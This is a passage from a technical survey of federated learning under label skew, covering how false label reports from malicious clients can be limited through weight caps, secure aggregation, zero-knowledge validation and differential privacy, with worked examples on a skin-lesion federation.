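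Honest clients might fail the check. All three inference methods assume that examples of a class affect the model similarly wherever they come from. In FedISIC, the clinics use different cameras, so one clinic's mole images may produce a gradient that resembles another class in the server's data. Random batches add more error. If 5% of a client's examples belong to a class, the class's share of a batch of 128 has a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The server can avoid the batch error by asking for a gradient on the client's full dataset, but a client with four examples of a class still gives a poor estimate of that class's gradient.

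Wrongly rejecting such clients would defeat one purpose of the reports, which is to account for unusual label distributions. A mismatch might be more useful as a reason to investigate, since it could come from a careless attacker or an honest mistake, such as a clinic listing its classes in the wrong order.

### Why the check needs unweighted gradients

Once the clients use WoLA, the server can no longer tell from their gradients which labels they hold. Each honest client sends roughly Σ_c q^c μ^c, so a server that estimates label shares from the gradient gets q every time. In the earlier attack on the dog, flower and frog federation, the objective was (0.50, 0.21, 0.29), and all clients sent (0.21, 0.21). That point in the triangle corresponds to shares of 0.50, 0.21 and 0.29, so the server would estimate the same shares for every client, including the liar.

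Ramakrishna and Dán observed this effect in a defence against their own inference methods. Each client repeated randomly chosen examples from its smaller class until both classes were the same size, which has the same average effect as WoLA with a uniform q. The true share of the studied class was below 20% or above 80%, but all the estimators returned about 50%. A client that has no examples of a class still leaves a trace under WoLA, because its gradient has no term for that class.

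The server therefore has to collect unweighted gradients, and it is most convenient to do this before it announces q. Each later check would require an extra exchange, and a malicious client that recognised the request could behave consistently for that exchange only.

### Setting q without reports

If the server fixes q in advance, malicious clients can't change it, but q may be far from the true label distribution. In FedISIC, a uniform q would give each of the eight classes 12.5%, although ordinary moles make up 49% of the images and the four rarest classes together only about 9%. The L1 distance between the two distributions is 0.87. Four malicious clients among 17 could shift an average of reports by at most 0.47, so here a uniform q would be further from the true distribution than the attacked average.

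By Bayes' rule, a uniform q raises the ideal classifier's odds of melanoma against an ordinary mole by a factor of about 2.8. If a mole is the only alternative, the classifier would give a melanoma probability of 41% to an image whose true probability is 20%. A screening programme might accept the extra false alarms to find more melanomas, but a doctor who relies on the stated probability would be misled.

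A clinic can correct for this after training by multiplying the model's output for each class by p_i^c / q^c and rescaling the results to add up to one. The clinic knows q and can count its own labels, so it doesn't have to report anything. In principle, the same correction would also work if liars had distorted q, since the honest clients know the distorted q. In the earlier 17-client example, it would bring the inflated probability of 51% back to 6%.

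However, the correction assumes that the model has learned each class well and gives accurate probabilities. It can't restore a class that q gave no weight, or repair damage from noisy gradients or attacks during training. None of the papers in this section tests it as a defence against false reports.

Outside statistics can bring q closer to the true distribution from the start. For a class that makes up 2% of the images, a random sample of 500 labelled images would estimate its share with a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points. The clean examples that BOBA uses would not help, because the server chooses equal numbers from each class. The statistics have to represent the federation's images, and national disease figures may not. If melanoma's share is 2% in q but 18% in the federation's images, each melanoma image gets a ninth of its proper weight. Malicious clients can't cause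 this error, but adding clients or rounds won't correct it.

### Correcting the loss at each client

FedLC, the method in *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022), needs neither reports nor a shared objective. During training, each client subtracts τ/(N_i^c)^{1/4} from the model's score for class c before it computes the loss, where N_i^c is the client's number of examples of class c and τ is a constant. For a client with 10,000 moles and 16 melanomas, the subtraction is 0.1τ for moles and 0.5τ for melanomas. To reach the same loss, the model has to give melanomas a higher score than it otherwise would, which offsets their rarity. If a client has no examples of a class, the subtraction is infinite, so the class drops out of the loss and the lack of examples doesn't push its score down.

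With 20 clients on CIFAR10, Federated Averaging reached 37.6% accuracy at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05 and 60.2% at 0.5, while FedLC reached 54.6% and 73.0%. FedLC aims for a low error rate averaged over the classes, so, like a uniform q, it does not fit the model to the true class mix. The CIFAR10 test set has the same number of images in each class, so these results cannot show how much accuracy this loses when some classes are much more common than others.

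FedLC was not tested against Byzantine clients, and its formula doesn't make honest gradients equal. In the example of the five clinics, the subtraction can be replaced with the logarithm of each class's share, from which the FedLC paper starts its derivation. If the model's scores for all classes are equal, every clinic's gradient is zero, so the clinics agree on the best model. But if the melanoma score is too high by 1, the four clinics without melanomas ignore that score and send zero, while the fifth sends 0.23. The median is zero, so a server that uses it never corrects the score.

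Erbani and colleagues left FedLC out of their comparison because it requires a value for τ. Without a shared test set, each client could only tune τ on its own data, and clients with different label mixes might choose inconsistent values. Erbani and colleagues also excluded BOBA because it needs data on the server.

### A cap on the weights

A federation could keep the reports but limit their effect by capping each WoLA weight at W. Honest clients would apply min(q^y / p_i^y, W) themselves, so the cap doesn't depend on the liars' cooperation. The weight of a class in an honest client's gradient is then at most W times the client's real share of that class. Averaged over honest clients of equal size, it is at most W times the class's true share of their combined data, whatever the liars report.

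The earlier attack by four of 17 clients raised a class from 2% to 25% of q. A cap of 2 would have this effect on honest clients:

| Client's true share of the class | Weight per example, no cap | Class's weight in the gradient, no cap | Weight per example, cap of 2 | Class's weight in the gradient, cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.5 | 25% | 2 | 4% |
| 5% | 5 | 25% | 2 | 10% |
| 20% | 1.25 | 25% | 1.25 | 25% |

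For a client with a share of 2%, the odds of the rare class against all others would rise by a factor of 2.6 instead of 16. The cap also reduces noise, because a handful of images can no longer dominate a batch. It doesn't help classes whose weight the false reports reduce, so the other classes still have only 13/17 of their proper weight.

The table also shows the cap's drawback. All three clients would otherwise give the class the same weight, but the cap makes their weights and gradients differ again, so false gradients are harder to detect. The weights differ even when every report is true. For example, the MoleMax client in Vienna needs a weight of about 30 for its few melanomas to reach 18% of the objective, and under a cap of 2 they would reach only 1.2%. The attack in the table produces a weight of 12.5 for a client with a 2% share, so a cap low enough to reduce that weight would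 also block the legitimate correction in Vienna.

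## What do label counts reveal, and what does hiding them cost?

A clinic's label report describes its patients. In FedISIC, New York's report would show no images of basal cell carcinoma, while Barcelona's would show that this cancer appears in more than a fifth of its images. Competitors or insurers could use such figures to see which diseases a hospital treats most. The data on a phone usually belongs to one person, so the label counts describe that person. Erbani and colleagues mention an image-recognition app whose users photograph different subjects depending on their age, so a user's label report might hint at how old they are.

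A hospital's counts cover many patients, and they usually expose an individual only to someone who already knows something about that person. A count of one in a rare class is risky because local people may be able to guess who the patient is. Large counts can be risky too. If a clinic adds only one patient between its May and June reports, and its melanoma count rises from 412 to 413, the difference reveals that patient's diagnosis. If all of a clinic's images show melanomas, anyone known to be in the dataset has a melanoma.

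Reporting proportions instead of counts gives little protection. If a clinic reports that a rare class makes up 0.0028571 of its data, it probably has one image of that class among 350, because 1/350 is the simplest fraction that matches the reported number.

One precaution is to report any count below a threshold, such as five, as zero. In FedISIC this would lose almost no information. The MoleMax client in Vienna would leave out its few basal cell carcinomas, but the federation has about 3,300. The precaution would work badly for the plant and animal photographs that Hsu and colleagues used, because the average user had far fewer photographs than there were species, so nearly every count would become zero.

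### Adding up counts that the server can't read

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' messages. In the earlier example, three clients hold three, two and one pictures of dogs. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number between 0 and 99, called a mask. The lower-numbered client adds the mask to its count and the higher-numbered client subtracts it. All results wrap around at 100, so 141 becomes 41 and −19 becomes 81.

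| Client | Dogs | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | + 57 + 81 | 41 |
| 2 | 2 | − 57 + 36 | 81 |
| 3 | 1 | − 81 − 36 | 84 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 206, which becomes 6 |

The server learns only that the clients hold six dogs in total. It doesn't know the masks, so any count could have produced the 41. The clients repeat this with new masks for flowers and frogs. If they report shares instead of counts, they first multiply the shares by 1,000 and round the results, since the protocol works with whole numbers.

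If client 3 loses its connection, the server gets 41 + 81, which becomes 22, although the other two clients hold only five dogs. In practical protocols, clients therefore generate their masks from short keys and give pieces of these keys to one another, so that the remaining clients can help the server remove the leftover masks.

A sum hides an individual report only if it includes enough other reports. If clients 2 and 3 both tell the server their counts, the server can subtract them from the sum to get client 1's. If the server collects a sum before and after a new client joins, the difference is the new client's report. Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) say in *ACORN* that applications need between 100 and 10,000 clients per sum for acceptable privacy and accuracy, but FedISIC has six clients.

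### Why the server can't take a median of hidden reports

Erbani and colleagues assume that the server is trustworthy, but suggest that federations could easily drop this assumption by using an off-the-shelf secure aggregation protocol. They also propose the geometric median as the defence against false reports. These two proposals don't work together as described, because secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the reports, which isn't enough to compute their geometric median.

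In the earlier example of five clinics, only one of which has melanomas, the average melanoma share is 10% and the geometric median is 0%. If all five clinics had the average mix instead, the geometric median would also be 10%. The server receives the same sum in both cases, so it can't determine which median is right.

The same conflict affects model updates. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* concludes that secure aggregation disables every countermeasure that requires the server to inspect individual updates.

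Falling back from the geometric median of label reports to their average may weaken protection against liars a little or a lot. In the earlier calculations with 17 clients, two liars had almost the same influence under both rules if every honest client held a different class. With eight liars and identical honest reports, the false class made up 47% of the training objective q under the average and none of it under the geometric median. The average therefore loses the most protection when clients have similar labels, which is also when WoLA is least necessary.

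These figures assume that every report is a real distribution, with no negative shares and a total of one. A server that can't read the reports can't check this. Suppose 16 honest clients have an average of 2% of their data in a rare class, and one liar wants that class to make up all of q. The liar reports a share of 16.68 for the rare class, and for every other class it reports minus the sum of the honest clients' shares. The 17 reports then add up to 17 for the rare class and zero for every other class. The liar's own shares add up to one, so checking the grand total wouldn't reveal the lie.

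### Proving that a hidden report is well formed

Input validation prevents this attack. Each client attaches a zero-knowledge proof to its hidden report. The proof lets the server verify a statement about the report without revealing anything else about it.

Bell and colleagues' system, ACORN, can prove that a hidden number lies in a given range. Suppose a client reports shares in thousandths, so that each number x should lie between 0 and 1,000. This is true exactly when c = x(1,000 − x) is not negative. The client shows this by writing 4c + 1 as a sum of three squares, which is always possible for a non-negative whole number c. For an honest share of 2%, x is 20 and c is 19,600, and

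4 × 19,600 + 1 = 78,401 = 280² + 1² + 0²

For the liar's 16,680, c is negative, so it can't be a sum of squares. The client sends the server sealed versions of x and the squares, which it can't change afterwards, and proves that the equation holds for them without revealing the values. Another proof rules out numbers so large that they wrap around.

ACORN also has a proof that exactly k entries of a vector are one and the rest are zero, and that proof includes an equation for the sum of the entries. A similar equation could require a client's shares to add up to 1,000. With both checks, every hidden report would be a distribution, and the earlier bound on how far lying clients can shift an average would hold again.

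A client could still prove that its report is valid and then apply the wrong masks. If client 3 subtracted 80 instead of 81 in the example, the total would come out as seven dogs. One version of the system, ACORN-detect, detects the error and aborts, but this allows one malicious client to block the calculation repeatedly. Another version, ACORN-robust, requires both clients in a pair to send a sealed copy of their shared mask. A mismatch shows that one of them is cheating, and the server can exclude that client's report.

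In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), each client splits its input and its proof into pieces and distributes them among the other clients, who check the proof together without being able to reconstruct the input. The pieces contain enough redundancy for the server to correct wrong results from malicious clients. The paper's error-correction formula implies that this works only if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious, so it would not cover the experiments with eight Byzantine clients out of 17.

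None of these systems can verify that a well-formed report is true. A client that claims all its data is in the rarest class has sent a valid distribution, and some honest clients might send the same one. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues define their protocol's output as the sum of all honest inputs and the well-formed inputs of some malicious clients. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) likewise guarantees only that malicious clients can do no more than misreport within the allowed range. Four lying clients among 17 could therefore still raise a class from 2% to 25% of q, just as they could without encryption.

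Stricter checks would exclude honest clients before they stopped liars. ACORN can also limit the length of a vector, which is greatest when a report puts everything in one class. But the MoleMax client in Vienna has 94.1% of its images in one class, and a limit that admits its report also admits the same shares in a different order, including 94.1% for a rare cancer. EIFFeL can enforce any public rule that uses only addition and multiplication, such as a maximum distance from published disease statistics, but that distance would also have to admit the most unusual honest clinic.

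Range checks are even less useful for raw counts. For Barcelona to report all its images, the limit must be at least 12,413 per client. The smallest FedISIC client could then claim 12,413 basal cell carcinomas and raise this class from 14% to 45% of the pooled images. The cap from Portnoy and colleagues would stop this, but the server needs to see every client's claimed size to calculate it.

### A geometric median from repeated sums

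The server can calculate a geometric median without reading any report if the clients do part of the calculation. Each step of Weiszfeld's iteration, described earlier, is a weighted average in which report p_i has the weight w_i = 1/‖p_i − y‖, where y is the current estimate. The server broadcasts y, and each client calculates its own weight and sends w_i p_i through secure aggregation, which gives the server only their sum. Each client's shares add up to one, so the entries of this sum add up to the total weight. The server divides the sum by that total and broadcasts the result as the next estimate. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui built their aggregation method, RFA, on repeated secure averages of this kind.

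This works as long as every client calculates its weight correctly, even if some of the reports are wrong. It would limit the damage from a clinic that miscounted its images. A Byzantine client, however, can lie about its weight. Suppose 16 honest clients are each 0.4 from the current estimate and have weights of 2.5, which add up to 40. A liar at a distance of 1 should have a weight of 1, or 2.4% of the total. If it uses a weight of 1,000 instead, it has 96%, and the server can't see which client is responsible.

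A range proof could limit the weights, but the limit must be high enough for honest clients that are close to the estimate. With a maximum of 10, the liar in the example would get 20% of the total weight, compared with 6% in a plain average. A lower maximum would reduce the liar's share, but it would also make the honest clients' weights more alike. Once the maximum is so low that all clients use the same weight, the result is a plain average.

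A better solution would be for each client to prove that its weight matches its report. The condition w_i² ‖p_i − y‖² = 1 uses only addition and multiplication, so a system like EIFFeL could in principle check it, with some allowance for rounding. Clients would also have to prove that they use the same report in every step. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues did not design EIFFeL for this, so its overhead here is unknown.

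Repeated sums also reveal more than a single sum. With 17 clients and ten classes, the reports contain 17 × 9 = 153 unknown shares, and each step gives the server ten new numbers. After 16 steps, the server has more equations than unknowns and might be able to reconstruct the reports, although it could not tell which client sent which. A server that stops after a few steps learns less but gets a less accurate median.

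Another way to keep some of the median's protection is to form small groups, run secure aggregation within each group, and take the geometric median of the group averages. This is bucketing applied to reports, and it has the same drawback that one false report can distort a whole group's average. Small groups also give less privacy, since in a group of three each report is mixed with only two others.

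### Splitting each report between servers

If a federation has two servers that don't share information, each client can split its report between them. Client 1, which has three dogs, could send 57 to one server and 46 to the other. The two numbers add up to 103, which wraps around to 3, but each alone is random. Each server can add up the pieces it receives from all the clients. If the servers also exchange suitably masked messages, they can multiply and compare hidden numbers, which lets them calculate a geometric median and reveal only the result.

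The client can no longer lie about its weight, because it doesn't calculate the weight itself, but it can still lie about its labels. If it does, the geometric median has the strengths and weaknesses described earlier.

*MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to model updates. It uses more than two servers, fewer than half of which may be malicious. The servers calculate how similar each pair of hidden updates is and use the results to group clients into clusters. Each cluster gets its own aggregate, which separates honest clients from malicious ones without requiring most clients to be honest.

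This clustering rule would work badly for label reports because an honest clinic with unusual patients could end up in its own cluster, and WoLA needs all honest clients to train towards the same q. FLAME, an older system with two servers, treats the smallest cluster as malicious, so it might discard such a clinic. The method of calculating with hidden numbers would still be useful with a different rule.

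Prio and its successors Prio+, Elsa and Whisper use several servers to add up hidden inputs and check that they are valid. According to Su, Bangalore and colleagues, in *SCIF*, when a server is malicious these systems mainly guarantee privacy and no longer guarantee valid inputs. A single dishonest server might therefore let a malformed label report into q, even if it can't read the other reports.

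Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo doubt that companies will use several servers. A company that runs all of them itself would have to isolate them from one another, which they consider rarely realistic. Using outside servers adds engineering work and operational risks. A group of hospitals may find this easier, since two members that don't fully trust each other could each run a server.

A single server could read all the reports without knowing who sent them. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* suggests this for model updates. A client passes its update to another client, which may submit it to the server or refuse. If it refuses, the sender tries another client. With label reports, the server could then apply any robust rule. But a report can identify its sender. Anyone who knows the Viennese department would recognise its report by the 94.1% moles. The protocol would also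 have to stop malicious clients from submitting several anonymous reports each.

### A slow protocol may be fast enough for one report

Researchers designed most of these systems for updates with thousands or millions of entries that clients send every round. A label report has one number per class, and WoLA needs it only once. The measured overhead is therefore higher than a label report would require.

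| System | What the researchers measured | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ACORN-detect | 1,024 entries of zero or one, 10,000 clients | 76 ms and 3.2 KB per client |
| ACORN-detect | 1,024 entries of 16 bits, 500 clients | 303 ms and 4.6 KB per client |
| EIFFeL | 10,000 entries, 100 clients | 94 MB per client |
| MUDGUARD | One round on CIFAR10 with the ResNet-18 network | 48 seconds and 5,909 MB, against 24 seconds and 758 MB without protection |

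The ACORN times are for a laptop, and a phone took about three times as long. Even so, a client could prove in about a second that its label report is valid. Proofs for gradients take much more computation. When Bell and colleagues trained a model with 273,000 parameters on CIFAR10 for 160 rounds, range proofs increased each client's total computing time from 56 to 258 minutes, but increased traffic by only 1%.

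EIFFeL's traffic grows in proportion to input length, so the 94 MB it needs for 10,000 entries would shrink to roughly 94 KB for ten classes, apart from any fixed overhead. The reduction is larger for rules that compare clients with each other. With ResNet-18's roughly 11 million parameters, comparing every pair among 17 clients takes about 1.5 billion squared differences per round, while comparing their ten-class label reports takes 1,360.

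The number of exchanges between server and clients also matters less for a single report. ACORN-robust needs 9 to 13 exchanges to add up the inputs of 1,000 clients, while Armadillo needs three. Because the server has to wait for slow devices in each exchange, needing fewer is a great advantage when inputs are added up in every training round, but hospitals could accept 13 exchanges once. Armadillo also saves work by adding up long encrypted inputs first and then only the short keys needed to decrypt the total. This saving would not carry over to a label report, because the keys would be longer than the input.

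Armadillo's published settings assume that at most 5% of clients are malicious, and the ACORN measurements allow for 10%. A federation that expects four of its 17 clients (24%) to lie would need different settings, which might add overhead.

Protecting the reports achieves little if the server can get the same information from the gradients. WoLA hides most traces of the label shares there, but the consistency check described earlier would expose them again. Even weighted gradients may also reveal the data itself. Wang and colleagues cite an attack that reconstructs training images from gradients, in some cases pixel by pixel. A hospital that doesn't trust the server with its label counts has good reason not to trust it with its gradients either. Protecting the gradients too brings back the overhead in every round, which for MUDGUARD meant twice the time and nearly eight times the traffic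 of unprotected training.

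## How does adding noise for privacy change the power of a false report?

Label totals published before and after a client joins give away that client's counts. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise. Dwork and Lei (2009), in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, call a randomised procedure K (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one entry and any set S of possible outputs,

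P[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[K(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With δ = 0 and ε = 1, changing one entry can make an output at most 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 3, the limit is 20 times, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. An entry can be a single image or everything a client holds.

In central differential privacy, a trusted server collects the raw reports and adds noise only to the combined result. In local differential privacy, each client randomises its report before sending it, so it does not have to trust the server. Of the two, only local noise can make a false report several times more powerful.

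### Each client randomises its own label

The standard local method for a single label is k-ary randomised response. With C classes, a client sends its true class with probability a = e^ε/(e^ε + C − 1) and each of the other classes with probability b = 1/(e^ε + C − 1). A client with many examples can draw one at random and randomise its label.

With ten classes and ε = 1, a is 23.2% and b is 8.5%. If no client has any melanomas, 8.5% of the messages still name melanoma, and if every client has nothing else, 23.2% do. The server has to stretch this narrow range to cover everything from 0% to 100%. If a share M of the messages names a class, the server estimates the class's true share as

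(M − b)/(a − b)

A liar skips the randomising and always names the class it wants to promote. After the server's correction, its message counts as

(1 − b)/(a − b) = (e^ε + C − 2)/(e^ε − 1)

reports for that class, which is 6.2 in the example. It also counts as −1/(e^ε − 1), or −0.58, for each of the other nine classes. The liar has the same effect as a client that reports 624% of one class and −58% of every other. Input validation would reject such a report, but it can't reject this message, which is just the name of a class.

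The next table assumes ten classes. Its estimates are for a class with a true share of 2% among honest clients, when 5% of all clients lie. The last column gives the standard deviation that the randomising alone causes.

| ε | Honest client sends its true class | Reports one liar counts for | Estimated share of the 2% class | Random error, 10,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 14.9 | 76% | 4.8 points |
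| 1 | 23% | 6.2 | 33% | 1.9 points |
| 3 | 69% | 1.5 | 9% | 0.3 points |
| No noise | 100% | 1 | 7% | 0 |

Adding clients reduces the random error, but it doesn't reduce the liars' effect if their share of the federation stays the same. That effect grows with the number of classes. With 100 classes and ε = 1, one liar counts for as much as 59 reports.

Without noise, liars can do little to make the model neglect a class, but local noise removes this protection. If the 5% of liars name other classes at ε = 1, the estimate for the 2% class falls to 0.95 × 2% − 0.05 × 58%, or about −1%. The server would have to treat this as zero, and WoLA would then give every example of the class zero weight. Liars can do the same to any class with a true share below about 3%.

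A client that lies about its label but then randomises it correctly counts for only one report on average, so a false report gains extra power only when the client skips the randomising.

Local privacy of this kind suits only very large federations. With 17 clients and ε = 1, the random error would be about 47 percentage points per class even if every client reported honestly.

### Why a better aggregation rule can't undo this

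*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) shows that the problem extends beyond randomised response. Local privacy requires each message to be almost independent of the client's data, so even a large change in the data changes the messages only slightly. An attacker can therefore imitate a large change in the data by making a small change to the messages.

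In the example with ε = 1, about 13.4% of the messages name the rare class when its true share is 2% and 5% of the clients lie. The same percentage would name it if every client were honest and the class's true share were 33%. The message counts for the other classes can also match in both cases, as long as those classes are common enough. A server that sees only the messages therefore can't distinguish the two cases, whether it averages the messages or takes their geometric median.

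Cheu and colleagues turn this argument into limits for every protocol in which each client sends one locally private message. If f of n clients are malicious, lies about the data alone can shift the estimated class shares by roughly f/n in L1 distance. Forged messages can shift them by roughly

(f/n) · √C/ε

up to constants and a logarithmic factor. An attacker therefore needs to control only a fraction of about ε/√C of the clients to make the estimate useless. With ten classes, this is about 3% at ε = 0.1.

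Some protocols come close to this limit by using a public random string to compress each client's message to a single bit, which gives a malicious client little choice in what to send. Others are just as accurate when everyone is honest but much easier to manipulate. For example, if each client sends one randomised bit per class, the possible shift is on the order of (f/n) · C/ε, which is √C times the limit.

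Cheu and colleagues recommend that operators make sure clients randomise correctly, for instance with software that proves to the server that it has not been altered. Alternatively, cryptographic protocols can add the noise to a hidden total, as a trusted server would, so each message needs little noise.

### Fake users and three countermeasures

Google, Microsoft and Apple have used local differential privacy to collect statistics from their users, such as browser homepages and popular emojis. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, studied an attacker who adds fake users to such a system to make chosen items look popular. For randomised response and a single chosen item, their formula gives the amplification derived above.

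They also analysed optimised unary encoding (OUE), in which a client sends one bit per class. The bit for its true class is 1 with probability 1/2, and each other bit is 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). A liar that sets one bit to 1 counts for 2 + 2/(e^ε − 1) reports, however many classes there are. At ε = 1 this is 3.2, so with ten classes OUE roughly halves the liar's power compared with randomised response. OUE is almost as accurate, because the random error with 10,000 clients is still 1.9 points.

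Randomised response is sometimes safer than OUE. At ε = 3, a liar counts for 2.1 reports under OUE but only 1.5 under randomised response. Under OUE, a liar can also set several bits at once, and each counts in full. An attacker who wants to promote two of ten classes at ε = 1 therefore does slightly better against OUE than against randomised response.

In one experiment, Cao and colleagues used census data from 389,894 people in 102 US cities. Fake users made up 5% of the total and promoted ten cities, with ε set to 1. The table shows how much the attack raised those cities' estimated combined share. Optimised local hashing (OLH) is a third protocol, in which users first map their item to one of a few values.

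| Protocol | No countermeasure | Normalisation | Removing detected fake users | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | 272 points | 43 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| OUE | 158 points | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| OLH | 118 points | 43 | 118 | 43 |

A real share cannot rise by more than 100 percentage points. Normalisation corrects such impossible estimates by subtracting the smallest estimate from all of them and rescaling the results to add up to one. It would not help in the ten-class example, where the false estimate of 33% looks like an ordinary share. If the other nine classes were equally common, it would even set them all to zero and give the rare class 100%.

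The detection method looks for groups of items that appear together in suspiciously many messages. Under OUE, every fake message supported the same ten cities, and the method found almost all the fake users. It failed under OLH, where each fake message supported only some of the ten. Attackers can also evade it under OUE by having each fake user promote a random selection of the items.

These results are discouraging for label reports, because a dishonest client may want to promote only one rare class. Group-based detection failed when there were only one or two target items. For a single target, Cao and colleagues tried a third countermeasure that identifies the promoted item from how often other items appear alongside it. When 5% of users were fake, its success depended on how common the genuine items were. Neither method applies under randomised response, because each message names a single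 class and an honest client could have sent the same message.

Fake users may also be cheap. Cao and colleagues cite a study that found phone-verified Google accounts selling for 3 to 50 cents. If an account were enough to join a federation with 10,000 genuine clients, an attacker could buy the 526 fakes needed to make up 5% of all clients for between $16 and $263.

Researchers have since attacked other locally private statistics, including rankings in *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) and triangle counts in networks in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* (2026). Neither Cheu and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues trained a model with the manipulated statistics, so the consequences for WoLA have been calculated but not measured.

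### A trusted server adds the noise

A trusted server can add much less noise. Dwork and Lei give the usual rule for numerical results. The sensitivity Δ is the largest L1 distance by which the result can change when one entry changes. If the server adds independent Laplace noise of scale Δ/ε to each number, the result is ε-differentially private. The average size of this noise is also Δ/ε.

Suppose the server averages n label distributions and adds noise to hide everything about any one client. Replacing one report with another moves the average by at most 2/n in L1 distance, so the noise for each class has scale 2/(nε). With 10,000 clients and ε = 1, this scale is 0.02 percentage points.

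With 17 clients, the noise scale is 0.12, far larger than the 0.02 share of a 2% class. The noise would make that share negative in about 42% of runs and push it above 25% in about 7%. In the earlier example, it took four lying clients to raise the share to 25%. Before any correction, the noise over all ten classes adds up to an average L1 error of about 1.2, compared with 0.46 from those four clients.

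Central noise does not change the influence of a false report, because the server does not have to rescale the result to correct for the noise. The earlier bound on how far false reports can shift an average still applies, and the noise adds random error to that shift. To reduce the standard deviation of the noise to half a percentage point at ε = 1, a federation needs about 570 clients with central noise but about 150,000 with randomised response.

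Hospitals may need to protect only individual images or patients, rather than everything about a client. To protect one image, the server can pool the raw counts and add noise of scale 2 to each class, because replacing one image changes two counts by one each. To protect a patient with up to ten images, the scale is 20. FedISIC has 23,247 images, so even noise of scale 20 would change the class shares very little.

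A hospital could add this smaller amount of noise itself without giving malicious clients much extra power. The smallest FedISIC client has about 440 images, so replacing one image changes its shares by at most about 2/440 in total. Noise of scale 0.005 per class would hide that change at ε = 1. Honest reports would stay close to real distributions, so the server could reject a report that contained a share of 500%.

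To hide its whole report from the server, the same client would need noise of scale 2. About a third of honest ten-class reports would then contain a number above 5, or 500%. The server could no longer reject a false claim of 500% without also rejecting many honest clients. Local noise therefore lets malicious clients tell bigger lies when it has to hide most of what a client reports.

### Can a robust rule make privacy cheaper?

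Robustness and privacy appear to have the same requirement, since both limit how much one input can change the result. Dwork and Lei argued that robust statistics are an excellent starting point for private ones. Changing one number usually moves a median much less than an average, which can move arbitrarily far if the numbers are unbounded. No finite amount of Laplace noise can hide one number in such an average.

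For label reports, however, a geometric median can be more sensitive than an average. Suppose nine of 17 clients hold only class A and eight hold only class B. The geometric median is 100% A. If one client switches from A to B, the median becomes 100% B. Its L1 change is 2, while the average's is 2/17. To cover this worst case, the server would need 17 times as much noise for the median as for the average.

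*Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two general reasons why robustness doesn't automatically provide privacy. Robustness guarantees depend on assumptions about how the honest data are distributed, while privacy must hold for any data. Privacy also requires the result to be insensitive to ordinary inputs as well as outliers, and the client that switches from A to B is not an outlier in either group.

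Dwork and Lei handle the worst case with a method called propose-test-release. The server proposes a limit on the sensitivity, then makes a noisy estimate of how many entries would have to change before the limit failed. If the estimate is large enough, the server releases the result with noise scaled to the limit. Otherwise it releases nothing.

Their algorithm for the median of single numbers requires more than about ln² n changes. With 17 clients, this threshold is about ten, but changing nine inputs can always move the median anywhere, so the server would usually refuse to release a median. With 10,000 clients, the threshold is about 87, which a federation with reasonably similar reports could meet.

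Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, found a more general conversion. It gives each possible answer a score, the number of inputs that would have to change before the robust rule returned something close to that answer. It then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to

e^(−ε · score/2)

Answers close to the robust estimate have low scores and are the most likely. Changing one input changes every score by at most one, so it changes the numerator of each answer's probability by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The normalising sum changes by at most the same factor, so the probability of any answer changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as differential privacy requires.

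For problems such as estimating the mean of a normal distribution, this conversion turns an optimal robust rule into an optimal private one, although the calculation is not always fast. Hopkins and colleagues caution that the relationship is more complicated for other problems. Their main results assume that the honest inputs all come from one distribution, but label reports from different clinics do not. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) extends the conversion to properties of the inputs themselves, such as their average, which is closer to what a server wants from label reports.

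Conversely, a private rule that almost never gives a bad answer is robust against a few liars. If changing one input multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, changing k inputs multiplies it by at most e^(kε). If the chance of a bad answer is one in a million, four liars at ε = 1 can raise it to at most 55 in a million. This gives no guarantee for the noisy average of 17 reports, because its value for the 2% class already exceeds 25% in 7% of honest runs, and multiplying 7% by 55 gives a bound above 100%.

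### Private gradients and a curious server

If clients don't trust the server with their label counts, they will want to protect their gradients too. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) studies a setup in which each client adds normally distributed noise to its gradient and the server applies a robust rule. The client adds noise to every entry of the gradient, so the length of the noise vector grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters.

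For a model with a million parameters, batches of 128 examples, ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁵ and gradients of length at most 1, the formula in the paper gives a noise vector about 150 times as long as the longest possible gradient. False gradients can easily go unnoticed among honest ones that contain so much noise.

For a robust rule called MDA, Guerraoui and colleagues could guarantee resilience only if the share of Byzantine clients was at most on the order of b/(√d + b), where b is the batch size and d is the number of model parameters. They concluded that combining privacy noise with Byzantine resilience is impractical for large models. But their analysis uses a sufficient condition, so training may still work when the condition fails.

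Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, replaced this condition with a limit that applies to any algorithm. Each of n clients holds m examples and wants to hide any one of them from a server that follows the protocol but is curious. If f clients are Byzantine and G² bounds the gradient dissimilarity, the training error is at least on the order of

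d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

up to logarithmic factors. Privacy alone causes the first term and robustness alone causes the third. The middle term is the extra cost of having both.

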